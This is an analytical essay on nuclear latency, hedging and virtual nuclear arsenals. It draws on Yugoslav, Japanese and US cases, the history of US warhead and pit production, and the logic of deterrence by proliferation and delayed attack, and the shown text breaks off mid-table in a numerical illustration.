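# Hedging, virtual nuclear arsenals and latency as a deterrent

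## What nuclear latency, hedging and deterrence mean

Nuclear latency is the technical capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them. Some governments have hoped that this capacity would protect them much as an arsenal would, because an enemy would have to consider that its actions might prompt them to build a bomb. Fuhrmann (2024), in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, calls this latent or weaponless deterrence and counts Argentina, Iran, Germany, Spain and Taiwan among the states that have tried it. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, said that a really smart state develops the capability and stops there, and called this "the best deterrence" (quoted in War on the Rocks). The idea has recently regained support. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, note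 that South Korean politicians now call openly for latency, and that in June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from the country's nuclear energy law.

Yugoslavia provided an early and unusually blunt example. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior commander, declared that whether his country would have to start producing an atomic bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". In Fuhrmann's account, he meant that if anyone invaded, Yugoslavia would arm itself with nuclear weapons and a third world war would follow, which other countries could prevent by keeping the peace. *Yugoslavia's Nuclear Legacy* (Koch, 1997) and *Tito's Nuclear Legacy* (Potter, Miljanic and Slaus, 2000) report a different condition, in which Kukoč was complaining about the "club" of nuclear powers and Yugoslavia might reconsider its abstinence if the club did not change its ways.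 The longer quotation in *A Doutrina Iugoslava de Defesa Total* (Bebler, 1988) fits this second reading better, since it ends with a plea for disarmament for everyone, though Kukoč may have said both things.

### From a reactor to a weapon

How seriously to take such a threat depends on how much work remains. To have a usable weapon, a state must obtain fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), build a device that sets off a chain reaction in it, and fit the device to an aircraft or missile. Specialists call the second step weaponization. Levite and Dalton add two less tangible tasks. The state must prepare its armed forces to guard, move and fire the weapons, and it must work out a strategy for holding the option in reserve while benefiting from it politically.

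Producing fissile material is usually the slowest part of building a weapon, because it does not occur in nature in a usable form. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which is tiny in mined uranium. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Either route takes specialised plants, trained people and materials that are hard to buy, and a state in a hurry must also expand from a pilot plant to nearly industrial scale. The IAEA assumes that a first weapon takes 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Yugoslavia ran a reprocessing laboratory at its Vinca institute, near Belgrade, from 1966. Officials there later admitted separating plutonium in the 1970s, but "only a few grams".

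Civilian nuclear power shortens this step because it uses the same machinery. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can go on enriching it for bombs, and a country that reprocesses spent fuel for its reactors already knows how to extract plutonium. By the time its leaders decide whether to build weapons, the country may have done much of the slow work. Even a research reactor can help. After 1976 the Soviet Union supplied Vinca with fresh fuel, and in 1997 Koch counted 48.2 kilograms of it in store, enriched to 80 per cent. That was nearly twice the IAEA's figure for one weapon, though the fuel was under the agency's inspection.

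Still, latency depends on more than the amount of nuclear material a state has. A state may have plenty of material but no working warhead design, or a design but too little material. Levite and Dalton warn that estimates based on material alone can mislead badly. Analysts rely on them anyway, because material is the ingredient that outsiders can most easily observe and count. Bebler thought that Yugoslavia could in theory have made 12 to 15 devices a year from 1982 or 1983. Koch found no public evidence of more than a rudimentary ability to reprocess, and Potter and colleagues, two of whom drew on their own experience inside the Yugoslav programmes, concluded that the weapons effort never reached an advanced state. Their view deserves more weight than Bebler's, because he did not show how he reached his number. But informed people differed this much about a country's latency even after the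 fact.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them but keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology, while the recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. IAEA inspectors check whether each member has declared its fissile material correctly and completely, but no international body has a standing mandate to look for work on warheads or missiles. A state can therefore go a long way towards building a bomb without clearly breaking the treaty.

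### Capability and intent

Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, describes latency as a spectrum. A country at the low end might have a uranium mine and a research reactor, while one at the high end might have large enrichment plants, experts in the right kind of explosives, and suitable missiles. Brewer insists that latency measures capability, not intent. Levite and Dalton use the word more narrowly, for capacity that builds up as an unintended by-product of peaceful or other military programmes. The broader definition is more convenient because it lets an observer describe a country's plants without first determining its motives.

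Hedging concerns a government's motives. The standard account is Ariel Levite's 2002 paper *Never Say Never Again*, which defines hedging as "maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain", a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly, within several weeks to a few years, using the country's own technical means. By this definition, a government that only appears to keep the option open is also hedging. Levite placed the strategy between pursuing a bomb and abandoning the pursuit, and used it to help explain why the dozens of nuclear states that people feared in the 1960s never appeared.

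*Living with nuclear hedging* (Bowen and Moran, 2015) summarises hedging as "nuclear latency with intent". Intent is hard to establish because outsiders have to infer it. Bowen and Moran would look at whether a programme has outgrown its civilian purpose or drawn in the military, how leaders talk about it at home, and how diplomats behave once other countries grow suspicious. None of these signs proves intent. Japan, for example, was among the countries Levite used to illustrate hedging in 2002. In 2026, he and Dalton judge that it could probably build a weapon within months, but they see little public evidence that Tokyo has active plans for a weapons option.

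Vipin Narang, a political scientist, has gone furthest in sorting hedgers by motive. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, treated hedging as one of four ways in which states pursue the bomb. His 2022 book *Seeking the Bomb* divides it further, and Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out the scheme. It works as a short series of questions:

- Does the state face an acute threat to its security? If not, Narang expects *technical hedging*: the state develops relevant technology and leaves the matter there, "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never".
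- If it does face such a threat, has a great power formally promised to protect it? If so, he expects *insurance hedging*. The state shortens its path to a bomb in case the protector lets it down.
- If it has no protector, do its politicians agree on wanting the bomb? If they do not, the result is *hard hedging*, in which the state waits at the edge of a decision that its own politics will not yet let it take. Brewer puts Iran between 2023 and 2025 in this group. If they do agree, the state stops hedging and goes for the weapon.

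Japan is Narang's example of an insurance hedger. Whenever its surroundings become more dangerous, Japanese leaders mention the possibility of going nuclear, and each time the United States reaffirms its nuclear umbrella. In Narang's account the message is aimed at an ally, while Fuhrmann sees the same capacity as a warning to China and North Korea. It can be both, and much of the confusion about whether latency "works" comes from not specifying which country it is meant to influence.

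The term threshold state is looser still. Brewer says it has no agreed definition, as do Levite and Dalton. In January 1977, two months before Kukoč spoke, a Mitre Corporation study for the Ford Foundation listed Yugoslavia as an "insecure" threshold state, along with Israel, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. This meant roughly that it had the skills to build a weapon and might have the motive. Levite and Dalton propose a much stricter definition. Their threshold state could have at least one explosive device within about three to six months of deciding to build it, and has a plan for doing so and an idea of how to exploit its position in the meantime. On their rough scale, a state with mere latency is more than two years from a weapon, and an ordinary hedger is more than six months away. A state that has already made the fissile cores and other components, as India and Pakistan had in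 the 1990s, is past the threshold even if it has assembled nothing, because only hours or days of work remain. Yugoslavia in 1977 had only a few grams of plutonium and was far from meeting this standard.

### What a deterrent threat needs

To deter is to persuade someone not to act. In Fuhrmann's terms, a defender tries to preserve the status quo by changing what a challenger expects to gain or lose from upsetting it. Deterrence by denial makes the action likely to fail. The Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built in the 1930s against a German invasion, was meant to work this way. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the challenger in response, even if the action would succeed. In 1994, for example, US Secretary of State Warren Christopher warned Iraq of a "horrendous price" if it tried to invade Kuwait again.

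A bomb that does not yet exist could in principle deter by denial or by punishment. In 1975 the Yugoslav newspaper *Borba* wrote of cheap, small nuclear weapons that could wipe out an invader's units and headquarters, which is denial. Kukoč's warning, as Fuhrmann reads it, relies on punishment, because the attacker would face a new nuclear-armed enemy and perhaps a world war.

Compellence is the use of a threat to make another state change what it is doing. The disagreement about Kukoč's condition matters here. If he meant that Yugoslavia would build a bomb if it were invaded, he was trying to deter an invasion, but if he meant that it would build one unless the nuclear powers disarmed, he was trying to compel them to disarm. The second threat looks hopeless, because it is hard to imagine the United States and the Soviet Union giving up their arsenals to stop Yugoslavia from starting one.

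Fuhrmann gives three requirements for deterrence. The defender must be able to punish the challenger or deny it what it wants. There must be some chance, even a small one, that the defender will carry out the threat. And the challenger must believe that it will be spared if it holds back. Scholars leave this last requirement, assurance, unstated more often than the other two. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated it with a man with a gun, whose threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener also understands "And if you stop I won't."

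A little algebra shows how the requirements fit together. Suppose the challenger would gain *B* by acting and that the punishment would cost it *C*. It puts the probability of punishment at *p* if it acts and at *q* if it does not. Acting is then worth *B* − *pC* to it, and holding back is worth −*qC*, so it holds back only when

*B* < (*p* − *q*)*C*.

Even an unlikely nuclear threat may deter, because a very large *C* can make up for a small *p*. But if *q* is as large as *p*, no punishment is severe enough to deter. With *p* at 50 per cent and *q* at 45, the threat has only a tenth of the force it would have if the challenger felt completely safe holding back.

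States with nuclear arsenals seldom have much trouble with *q*, the chance that they carry out the threat even if the opponent complies, because few governments expect an unprovoked nuclear strike. Their difficulty is with *p*, the chance that they carry it out if the opponent defies them, because the opponent may doubt that they would really use the weapons. A state that threatens only to build a bomb is in nearly the opposite position. Building a bomb is a far less drastic step than using one, so the threat is easier to believe, but the opponent may well suspect that the state will build the bomb whatever the opponent does.

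In Yugoslavia's case that suspicion would have been right. Potter and colleagues describe a secret meeting in June 1974, less than a month after India's first nuclear test, at which officers told the heads of the main research institutes to use an expanded civilian power programme as cover for a military one. Ivo Slaus, one of the article's three authors, attended. At a second meeting that December, participants heard again that Yugoslavia planned to develop nuclear weapons. The programme therefore already existed in March 1977, when Kukoč implied that others could still keep Yugoslavia from building a bomb. The work went slowly, and the country's presidency ended it in 1987.

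### A disarmed world and a lone hedger

Much of the writing on latent deterrence is about a hypothetical world in which all the major powers could build nuclear weapons but none has them. In his 1984 book *The Abolition*, the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads and keep the ability to rebuild them. In his view, an aggressor would still expect annihilation, though after a few more steps. Later writers called this capacity a virtual nuclear arsenal. Other writing is about today's world, in which nine states have nuclear weapons and countries without them, such as Japan and Iran, have tried to get some protection from their latency.

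Fuhrmann complains, fairly it seems, that the debate has focused on a disarmed world and then applied its conclusions to the armed one. Critics of Schell's scheme say that factories and skills deter less well than finished weapons. This is a serious objection to Schell, because he wants to replace weapons with the ability to build them. It proves little against a lone hedger such as Japan, which has no arsenal to give up and for which weak protection may still be better than none.

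The dangers also differ. If every major power has disarmed, the first to rebuild has a temporary monopoly, so each has a reason to start as soon as it suspects the others of starting. A lone hedger with a nuclear-armed enemy cannot gain a monopoly. Its danger is that the enemy, protected by its own arsenal, will destroy its plants before it has anything to retaliate with. A measure that reduces one of these dangers may not reduce the other. Factories protected in tunnels might calm a disarmed world, where each power wants to be sure that it could catch up. But if a single state under suspicion builds them, its enemies may see them as the last stage before a bomb.

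There is also more evidence about lone hedgers than about a disarmed world. Nobody has observed a disarmed world, so arguments about it rest on logic and analogy. The record of lone hedgers since 1945 includes threats, disputes and air strikes, although it is often hard to tell whether latency caused these events or merely accompanied them.

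## How a virtual nuclear arsenal would be built and kept ready

Similar plans came before and after Schell's plan for a disarmed world. Between 1946 and 1997, American officials, strategists and campaigners drew up at least six schemes that relied on the capacity to build weapons. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Christopher Ford (2010) traces their history and then asks what a country would have to do to run one. Ford had defended a version of the idea on his government's behalf in 2007, as the US special representative for nuclear non-proliferation, so his long list of its difficulties deserves some attention.

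### Six designs, 1946 to 1997

The oldest design dates from March 1946, before the Soviet bomb, when a group of US officials and advisers under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The plants would still have to stand on some country's soil, and a token United Nations guard could not stop the host from seizing them. The group therefore wanted to spread similar plants and stockpiles among the leading nations. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, and the first would have gained little. This would also reassure other countries, which had to trust American intentions or start secret programmes of their own as long as all the bomb factories were American.

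In books published in 1960 and 1984, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn argued for a "mobilization base", meaning industry that can switch quickly to making arms. He thought a country with such a base could sign arms-control treaties more safely, because the other side, by which he meant Soviet leaders, would know that cheating would set off a build-up from which they could expect to gain nothing. He meant the base to back up an existing arsenal, not replace it.

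Schell wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but he thought that earlier plans for disarmament had always ended up needing a world government, which hardly anyone wanted to found. His plan relied instead on the knowledge of how to build a bomb, which nobody can erase. If one country cheated, its victims could use that knowledge to rearm too, so Schell treated it as the guarantee of a ban, although most people saw it as the fatal weakness. The treaty would permit and regulate preparations for rearmament, and "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation".

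As the Cold War ended, the aim shifted from abolition to deep cuts. In 1990 two defence consultants, Ted Gold and Rich Wagner, suggested that the United States keep small forces and stop developing further weapons at a chosen point before deployment. Their proposal covered all kinds of arms. Three years later a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force applied similar reasoning to nuclear weapons and called the result "virtual abolition". The major powers would accept intrusive inspection and keep just enough weapons to deter a nuclear attack on their own territory. They could risk such small arsenals because each could rebuild a large one if another power broke out of the agreement.

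Michael Mazarr, a security scholar, developed the idea of a virtual nuclear arsenal in a 1995 article and a 1997 edited book. He wanted to push nuclear weapons to the margins of world politics by taking all of them out of daily service, while leaving their owners some of the protection they were used to. Countries would partly dismantle their weapons, for example by taking the warheads off missiles. This appeals even to people who doubt the rest of the scheme, because nobody can accidentally launch a nuclear strike with a missile that has no warhead.

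| Design | What stays | What goes | How weapons return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson and Lilienthal, 1946 | Plants and stockpiles under an international owner, spread among nations | National ownership of nuclear plants | After governments seize the plants and convert them |
| Kahn, 1960 and 1984 | The arsenal, plus industry that can enlarge it | Whatever a treaty limits | Fast enough to make cheating unprofitable |
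| Schell, 1984 | Knowledge, factories and regulated preparations | All nuclear weapons | From a state of readiness that the treaty defines |
| Gold and Wagner, 1990 | Small forces and finished but undeployed designs | Large standing forces | After a preset interval |
| RAND, 1993 | A few weapons and the capacity to make many more | Most of the arsenal | Many hundreds, or one or two thousand, within months |
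| Mazarr, 1997 | Missiles, guidance sets, warheads and fissile material, stored apart | Weapons ready for use | A few dozen within days or weeks |

The speeds in the last column depend mostly on what the state has stored. Under Mazarr's proposal, a state could have a few dozen weapons in a few days because it would only need to assemble them from parts that already exist, including the difficult ones. Schell's factories would have to make those parts, starting with the plutonium. But a state that keeps finished parts has disarmed much less. Harald Müller, a German specialist on disarmament, objected to virtual arsenals as a permanent arrangement partly for this reason. He argued that they would preserve institutions whose staff had an interest in preventing the last step to zero, and would keep people thinking of nuclear war as possible at any time.

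### What upkeep would involve

If the major powers agreed to such a scheme anyway, each government would first have to decide which weapons it wanted to be able to rebuild, and how many. A few crude weapons might be enough if it only wanted to threaten cities. To threaten a rival's own rebuilt weapons, it would need accurate missiles with compact warheads, and probably more of both. The number would also depend on how much warning inspectors could give and whether several rivals might rearm at once. In 2010 Ford could find almost nobody who had thought seriously about these questions.

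In the 1990s, engineers at Sandia, one of the US weapons laboratories, were taking over the production of neutron generators, the components that supply a burst of neutrons as a warhead goes off. Midway through the move, planners decided that Sandia should also be able to supply generators for the warheads in the inactive stockpile, and the engineers had to revise their plans and separate design work from production again. Even then they could make at most about 1,500 generators a year, while the old plant in Florida could make 6,900. They advised later planners to build for the high end of the estimates of demand.

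That advice is expensive to follow, because an idle weapons factory costs nearly as much as a busy one. After President George H. W. Bush's cuts of 1991 roughly halved the rate of US warhead production, a 1992 study found that the size and cost of the weapons complex had barely changed. Michael Wheeler, who wrote a chapter of Mazarr's book, expected that much of the American nuclear establishment would remain even if the arsenal became virtual. The change would therefore probably save little money.

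A government can make its warheads easier to build by choosing a simpler design. Kahn made the same point about tanks. The best turret for the M-60 was a single casting, but only a few foundries could make one, so a country that wanted to produce tanks in a hurry would do better with a slightly worse turret made in several pieces. American warheads pose the same problem. Their designers fitted as much explosive power as they could into very little weight and space, and some of the experts Ford interviewed doubted that a new generation could rebuild them at all, at least quickly and reliably. France seems to have prepared for this problem. According to Ford's interviewees, it tested a simplified version of its main warhead in the 1990s, just before it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests.

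The factories would also have to survive an attack. A missile submarine on patrol is very hard to find, but one tied up at a pier, with its missiles in one depot and its warheads in pieces in another, is useless if an enemy destroys the pier, either depot or the roads between them. The United States has concentrated its nuclear weapons work at fewer sites, going from 15 in 1980 to eight by 2005. Laboratory staff told Ford that even a simple conventional attack on Pantex, the plant in Texas that assembles and takes apart warheads, would cripple the whole complex. A country that relied on its factories would have to duplicate them, bury them or both.

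Aircraft are the easiest means of delivery to keep in reserve. An air force can go on buying planes with mountings for nuclear bombs and electronics that withstand radiation, and train some pilots to use them. Long-range missiles are harder to justify in a disarmed world unless the country also wants them for conventional warheads. Crews also lose their sharpness, even in an air force that still has nuclear weapons and handles them regularly. In 2007 US airmen loaded nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber without realising it and flew them across the country. Air Force investigators traced the mistake to a loss of focus on the nuclear mission that went back to 1991.

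The people who design and build warheads may be harder to keep than the buildings. American designers told Ford that people learn the craft by doing it beside someone older. By the late 1990s, 34 per cent of the scientists and engineers in the US weapons complex were over 50, compared with 20 per cent of those nationwide. Britain stretches its warhead work into long, slow production runs so that its technicians always have something to do. Russia takes apart and rebuilds part of its stockpile every year, and few of its warheads reach the age of 15. But both countries keep these skills alive by building nuclear weapons, which a disarmed country could not do.

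Inspectors would have to confirm that the parts stayed apart and that nobody had hidden a complete weapon. Much of the upkeep would make this harder. Spare components are small and easy to hide, and a drill in which crews practise reassembly looks like the start of actual reassembly. Each country would also want to employ weapon designers to recognise cheating by others, and outsiders would find it hard to tell them from a team that was itself cheating. Acheson and Lilienthal's group accepted a version of this reasoning in 1946, when it wanted the international authority to do its own research on atomic explosives so that nobody else would know more. Thorough inspections would also produce an accurate list of targets for anyone planning an attack. Mazarr conceded that verification and survival "trade off fairly directly" and that the problem might have no solution. Ford adds that the problem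 can reinforce itself, since governments that distrust the inspections will demand more preparations, which make inspection harder.

All this would have to continue for decades with no visible result. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND authors, predicted that success would lead to indifference, as budgets went to needs that seemed more pressing. US experience gives this some support. After the United States stopped testing in 1992, it was supposed to stay able to resume underground tests within two years of an order, but according to Ford, by 2010 this readiness had long existed more in theory than in practice.

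### How fast the capacity decays

The best-known case of decay is that of Fogbank, the code name for a material whose composition is secret. Journalists have guessed that it is an aerogel, a very light solid, which fills part of the space between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. The United States made it in the 1980s for the W76, a warhead for the Navy's submarine missiles, and then closed the plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that builds and maintains US warheads, began planning in 2000 to refurbish the W76, it found that nobody could make Fogbank any more. It had kept few records, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left.

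In 2009 GAO, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NNSA had spent $69 million on the problem and that the date for the first refurbished warhead had slipped by a year, from September 2007 to September 2008. As Ford recounts, the old process had let in an impurity that improved the material. The new process was cleaner, so the new Fogbank was too pure to work. Technicians now add the impurity on purpose. No archive could have preserved this knowledge, because the people who made the original Fogbank didn't know about the impurity.

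The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favours smaller arsenals, argued that GAO's findings on Fogbank showed bad management rather than a loss of expertise. GAO did find that NNSA had a plan to reduce this risk and failed to carry it out effectively. In answers that the Center published, NNSA said that such troubles are normal when starting to make a complex material, but that the retirement of experienced staff had made them worse. These accounts are largely compatible, since better managers might have avoided the delay but would still have had to rediscover the process. A year's delay and $69 million were a modest setback for a country with thousands of working warheads, but a year could be far too long in Mazarr's scheme, where rivals could reassemble weapons in days or weeks.

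Plutonium pits, the cores that set off the first stage of a warhead, have caused more problems. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made them at scale until 1989, when the government closed it because of plutonium contamination. The closure interrupted production of pits for the W88, another submarine warhead. With the Cold War ending, officials saw little need for more pits. They then realised that checking the W88 without nuclear tests would mean removing pits from the stockpile, and that they could not replace them.

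Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, took over pit production from Rocky Flats. It had less space and had to meet modern safety rules that Rocky Flats had never met, so it cast the plutonium instead of using wrought metal as Rocky Flats had. Cast metal is slightly weaker, which raised doubts about a warhead with very small margins for error. Los Alamos delivered its first pit in 2003, but it did not pass NNSA's quality review until 2007, 18 years after Rocky Flats closed. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, counts 31 W88 pits from Los Alamos between 2007 and 2011. The next pit to qualify for the stockpile, for a new warhead, the W87-1, did not come until late 2024.

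The United States would probably need less time in an emergency than these dates suggest. For much of the period it did not want many pits. Some of the delay came from environmental rules, which a frightened government might waive, and from the requirement that new pits match the old ones almost exactly without a test explosion. In the 1940s Americans started from nothing and built working bombs in a few years with primitive calculating machines, though those bombs were far too big for a modern missile. Many of the warnings about lost skills also come from people at the weapons laboratories, who benefit when Congress believes them. Still, the record shows fairly clearly that a country can lose, within about 20 years, the ability to rebuild a *particular* sophisticated weapon, even while it maintains a large arsenal and employs thousands of specialists.

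Pits last much longer than the skill of making them. Liang reports that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded in March 2026 that pits are "aging slowly" and that the changes so far do not cast doubt on the performance of present weapons. In 2006 the same group had put the minimum life of most types at more than 100 years. This durability favours Mazarr's stored parts over Schell's factories. A country that wanted to rebuild 1,000 weapons, as in the RAND scheme, would need twelve and a half years to make all the pits at 80 a year, the rate that US law now requires. If it had kept the old pits, it could start assembly at once. But modern warheads also use tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion. Half of any stock decays about every 12 years, so someone has to keep producing it.

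Some disarmers welcome the decay. If governments gave up their weapons on the understanding that they could rebuild them, and then forgot how, the world would have disarmed without intending to. But countries would forget at different speeds. Mazarr thought this fairly easy to manage, because a lead of a few hundred weapons would not let one side destroy the other's forces in a first strike. Ford was not reassured, and his doubt seems justified. Several hundred weapons would be an enormous advantage in a world with no others, and a country with a Fogbank problem might have none for a year.

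### De-alerting and the "responsive" complex

No nuclear power has adopted a virtual arsenal, but several parts of the idea are already policy. De-alerting means lengthening the time a government needs to launch its weapons, so that it cannot fire them by accident or on a false alarm. President Bush did this in September 1991 when he ordered US strategic bombers to stand down from alert. Taking the warheads off missiles and storing them elsewhere goes further. In a summary of his study, *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (2010), Ford calls de-alerting a subspecies of reconstitution, and says reconstitution could equally well be called an extreme form of de-alerting. Both reduce the risk of an accident in quiet times but may increase it in a crisis. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, warned that crews who had not recently mated warheads to missiles would make more errors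 if they had to do it in a hurry.

The United States has also used spare capacity as a hedge against having cut its arsenal too far. Its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review set out a policy of "lead and hedge", under which the country would reduce its deployed weapons but store many of the withdrawn warheads in case relations with Russia or any other country worsened. George W. Bush's administration wanted to replace some of the stored warheads with a "responsive" complex of laboratories and factories that could make new ones when needed. Barack Obama's administration agreed, and its 2010 review said that the United States could hold fewer warheads in reserve as the factories recovered.

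By late 2026 the factories had only partly recovered. Under a 2018 plan, Los Alamos is to make 30 pits a year and a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina another 50. In 2023 GAO judged that this was probably NNSA's largest ever investment in weapons production. The law required 30 pits from Los Alamos in 2026 and requires 80 in all in 2030, but according to ExchangeMonitor, a trade publication, the laboratory has been aiming to reach 30 in 2028. In April 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a House subcommittee that Los Alamos had "just begun" to produce pits (Salem 2026, in *EnergySec*). Actual numbers are hard to find. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether NNSA had met its legal targets, a spokesman declined to answer because the information was classified. Such secrecy is a problem for any government that hopes to impress rivals with what it could build.

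The administration now wants to produce pits much faster. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) describes a February 2026 memo in which a senior NNSA official told Los Alamos to reach 60 pits a year by the end of 2028 and to be able to expand to 100. Savannah River cannot help by then, because GAO expected the plant to be complete in September 2035, at a cost of over $22 billion. In October, NNSA set a baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building alone, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) accuses NNSA of cutting corners on safety to solve a problem that leading scientists say does not exist. JASON's findings on pit ageing partly support this criticism, but JASON also advised NNSA to keep building production capacity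 in case the pits deteriorate later.

Like pit production, uranium and lithium processing are bottlenecks. A new uranium plant at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which will replace an 80-year-old building, was nearly $4 billion over budget and eight years late when GAO (2025) reviewed it. Liang puts the cost of the new lithium plant there at $6 billion, at least four times earlier estimates. Across all the large projects under construction, GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that total overruns had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023, and total delays from 9 years to 30. The auditors blamed poor management, weak suppliers and rising prices more than any loss of knowledge. For two decades the country relied on old stocks of "binary" alloy, the material for the cases that enclose a warhead's essential components, but on 5 November 2026 the Department of Energy's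 *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that Y-12 could make it again.

Ford concluded that the idea is more useful for reducing arsenals than for abolishing them. Rivals who distrust each other would probably refuse to trade their last weapons for factories, and countries that trusted each other enough to agree might no longer need the factories. Mazarr thought instead that states could accept virtual arsenals while seeing each other much as they did just after the Cold War. The difficulty of upkeep supports Ford's view. A problem like Fogbank delays a refurbishment while the United States still has thousands of warheads, but if it had none, the same problem could leave it unarmed while a rival rebuilt. Using the idea only to reduce arsenals still depends on working factories, though, and 16 years after the 2010 review the United States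 is still building several of them.

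## Three ways a bomb that does not exist can deter

A lone hedger such as Japan has no old warheads to reassemble. If its latency protects it, that must be because opponents expect to suffer later. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann distinguishes three such expectations, which he calls deterrence by proliferation, by delayed attack and by doubt. Governments often rely on more than one.

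### Deterrence by proliferation

In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build nuclear weapons, but not to use them, if another country challenges it. Other governments have reason to fear this because they could no longer attack the state so freely. The United States went to war against Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011, neither of which had nuclear weapons, whereas an attempt to depose Kim Jong Un in North Korea would be extremely risky. A newly armed state may also take more chances abroad, and its weapons add to the danger of an accident or a false alarm. Proliferation can also hurt foreign leaders politically at home. In the 2008 US presidential campaign, Barack Obama blamed the Bush administration for the growth of North Korea's nuclear programme.

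Two Middle Eastern leaders made threats of this kind openly. In 1961 President Gamal Abdel Nasser declared that Egypt would "secure atomic weapons at any costs" if Israel built them. In 1974 the Shah of Iran reportedly boasted that his country would have nuclear weapons "without any doubt, and sooner than one might think". He added that if other countries tried to arm themselves, any country's interest might require it to do the same. Richard Helms, the US ambassador, read the remark as a warning, though some Western newspapers took it as an announcement. Helms cabled Washington that Iran "could not stand idly by" if countries such as Israel or Egypt went nuclear. Both leaders were implicitly promising to stay unarmed if their rivals did.

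Neither case is strong evidence that such threats deter. Most observers believe that Israel assembled its first bomb in 1967, six years after Nasser's threat, and Egypt never built one in reply. The Shah's warning came too late to affect Israel, and it is hard to tell whether it affected Egypt. Still, both men chose the only one of the three mechanisms that could have worked for their purpose. A threat to build a bomb if another country does is believable, but nobody would believe a threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country merely because it had built one.

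This kind of deterrence fails most easily when the opponent wants something badly, because the punishment is fairly mild. It also fails if the opponent has no assurance that the state will otherwise stay unarmed. Building the bomb would also hurt the state itself, through the expense, probable sanctions and quarrels with its allies, so it may not carry out the threat over a small matter.

### Deterrence by delayed attack

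A state can go further and threaten to build at least one bomb during a conflict and then use it. Schell's disarmed world would have depended on this threat. The punishment is the same as in ordinary nuclear deterrence, but it might come days, months or even a few years after the first attack. The threat can be plausible despite the delay because governments treat nuclear weapons as a last resort and tend to consider them seriously only when a war has gone on for a long time. President Nixon's nuclear alert of October 1969, the first real American attempt to bring nuclear weapons into the Vietnam War, came about four years after US combat troops arrived. In that time, a country with a capable nuclear industry could make a lot of progress towards a bomb.

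Fuhrmann's main example is Japan. No credible analyst thinks that Japan has a bomb, but in 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that it could make at least a crude one within a year, and other estimates range from under six months to two years. Japan might therefore be able to build a weapon during a long crisis with China or North Korea and strike back with it. In *Influence Without Arms*, a talk on his book of that name, Fuhrmann (2024) quotes an unnamed Japanese defence official who thought that "the process of building nuclear weapons will begin" if a North Korean missile hit Japanese soil. He also quotes two former defence ministers, one of whom called the country's latency a "tacit nuclear deterrent". These remarks show that some Japanese officials believe in the deterrent, but not that anyone in Beijing or Pyongyang does.

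For the threat to work, the opponent must believe that the state will survive long enough to finish the bomb and will then dare to use it. Its survival is doubtful if the opponent wants to conquer it or remove its government. In 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union overran Poland in little more than a month, and probably none of today's non-nuclear countries could build a bomb in time to stop a campaign like that. The threat to use the bomb is also hard to believe, at least from Japan, because both of its likely opponents have nuclear arsenals. If Japan fired its first crude bomb at one of them, it would invite a far larger reply.

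### What a delay does to a threat

A threat to build a bomb, or to build one and use it, delays the punishment, so the opponent has to think further ahead. Any American official can see that bombing North Korea's capital might start a nuclear war, but it takes more imagination to see that a country without nuclear weapons might acquire them during a war, or some years after losing one. Leaders who think of the country as non-nuclear may never consider this. Sir Michael Quinlan, a strategist and former official in the British defence ministry, objected to weaponless deterrence for this reason. He thought it imprudent to count on "a world-wide and long-sighted wisdom".

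Delay also gives the opponent time to stop the state from building the bomb. The opponent can try sanctions, offer aid and security promises in exchange for restraint, or destroy the plants. The more months the state needs, the more of these the opponent can attempt. An opponent that expects to succeed may not be deterred by the state's threat to build a bomb.

Even an opponent that expects to suffer consequences will care less about them if they come later. Criminologists have found that a long gap between crime and punishment weakens deterrence, much as the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764. Governments behave similarly. The United States helped Iran's nuclear programme from the 1950s until the 1979 revolution because the benefits were immediate, although American officials recognised the possible long-term dangers.

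A simple calculation, with invented numbers and purely as an illustration, shows how the last two effects combine. Suppose that a ready arsenal would impose an expected cost of 100 on an attacker. A latent state needs *T* months to build its bomb, and in each month there is a 10 per cent chance that someone stops it. The attacker also discounts future costs by 2 per cent a month. The expected cost is then

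100 × (0.9 × 0.98)^T.

| Months to a bomb | Chance that nobody stops it | Weight after discounting | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 100 |
| 6 | 53% | 0.89 | 47 |
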